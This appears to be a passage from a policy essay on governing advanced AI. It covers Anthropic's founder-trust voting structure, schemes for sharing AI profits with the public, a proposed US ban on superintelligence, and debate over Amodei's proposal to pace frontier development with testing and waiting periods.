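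The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 days. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share, and if they cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Four people can therefore decide a shareholder vote, and if only three founders remained, two could. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. In June, before the filing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. How secure the trust is will depend on who can amend its powers once the company has public shareholders.

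This structure makes it difficult for an investor to take over Anthropic and drop its safety commitments, and no founder can control the company alone. But the trustees choose their own successors, and people who use Claude or lose work to it have no vote. A legislature could require broader representation. German law, for example, gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, although the shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

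### A payment or a say

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has also put about 5 percent of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. These shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. The fund could do a lot of good with the money, but it would not give the public any influence over the company. Most plans to share AI's income have the same limitation.

| Scheme | What people get | Whether they gain a say |
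|---|---|---|
| Public stake in AI companies | Dividends or public services | Only if the shares carry votes and citizens can direct how to cast them |
| Tax on AI profits | Cash or public services | No, beyond the votes they already have |
| Universal capital grant | Investments of their own | Seldom, because fund managers usually cast the votes |
| Tools that raise the value of human work | Wages | Yes, as long as employers would miss them |

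A public stake could bring real influence, but a legislature would have to insist on shares with enough votes. Under Anthropic's structure, a state fund that bought every share on public sale would still be outvoted by the founders. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund. Whittington's *Bernie Sanders wants to seize the means of information with AI* condemns the proposal as socialism and associates it with the failure of the Soviet Union. A more persuasive, narrower version of this objection is that the government would own, regulate and buy from the same companies, and a president who wanted an obedient AI could apply pressure in all three ways.

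People can rely on payments from a public fund only to the extent that the law protects them. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year, because the dividend depended on the annual budget and residents had no right to the money. They could still vote against the politicians responsible.

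The state could tax AI profits without owning any AI systems or companies. If AI companies made $2 trillion a year in profit in the United States and paid a quarter of it in tax, each of roughly 270 million adults could receive about $1,850 a year. Replacing wages would take far larger profits or a much higher tax rate. Congress would have to pass the tax, and other countries would have to cooperate to stop companies from moving their profits abroad. A government that lived on this revenue would also need its citizens' taxes less, which could make it less accountable to them, as the history of oil states suggests.

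A capital grant gives people assets, so a government that wanted to stop the income from them would have to confiscate property rather than cut a budget. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed capital accounts, along with wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just argued in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI was moving far faster than political institutions.

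Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of buyers built up large holdings. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop a family from selling to raise money in an emergency.

Tools that make people's work more valuable could preserve their power to strike. A nurse with a good diagnostic assistant might do some of a doctor's work, and the hospital would still need the nurse. Governments could favour such tools when funding research, and lower taxes on wages relative to taxes on machines. Wage insurance could help people stay in work after losing a better-paid job. If it covered half the loss, someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 a year would receive an extra $10,000 a year.

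Developers and employers would have to choose these tools even when full automation was cheaper. The tools might also speed up the replacement they were supposed to prevent. For example, an assistant that records every correction a loan officer makes is collecting data that can be used to train a system to replace the officer.

### A ban on superintelligence

One alternative to dividing control of a superintelligence is not to build one. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* outlines a bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban the development and use of superintelligence, and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process. The agency would monitor the strongest systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty",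 and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump has resisted calls for oversight much less strict than a ban. Other countries would also have to agree, or the ban might only change who built the system. The bill's sponsors want to make international agreements an aim of US policy.

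The definition is broad, covering systems that match human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks and systems that developers could easily modify to do so. The strongest systems of 2026 arguably already meet it, though none is a superintelligence in the usual sense. The new agency would therefore have a lot of discretion over which systems to ban. Since a cabinet secretary answers to the president, a president could use that discretion to punish one company and spare another. Approval by an independent commission, with review by the courts, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

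### Sixty to ninety days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation that would slow the leading companies. These companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a model's training or release.

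The plan also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

The wait might not gain much time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates are not independent, because both use models from the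 AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had earlier hoped pacing might gain a year or two. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). In September, Sacks had suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which drew attention to AI reform, was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political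 ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

Some people who want regulation share the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

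Who would bear the costs of compliance matters more than Amodei's motives. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would lose 0.1 percent of it, while one with $100 million would lose half. Lawfare notes that Amodei has argued for exempting smaller companies that are not at the frontier, which would answer much of the charge. If the waiting period applied only to models more capable than any rival's, it would delay the leading company most and give the others time to catch up, but if every company had to wait equally long, the leader would stay ahead.

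The power to block models would also move authority from companies to the government. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland sees huge problems with this power but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. A company could challenge a refusal in court, where the judge would need experts with access to the model. If the government wrongly approved a friendly company's model, the company would have no reason to appeal, and outsiders might not know there was anything to challenge.
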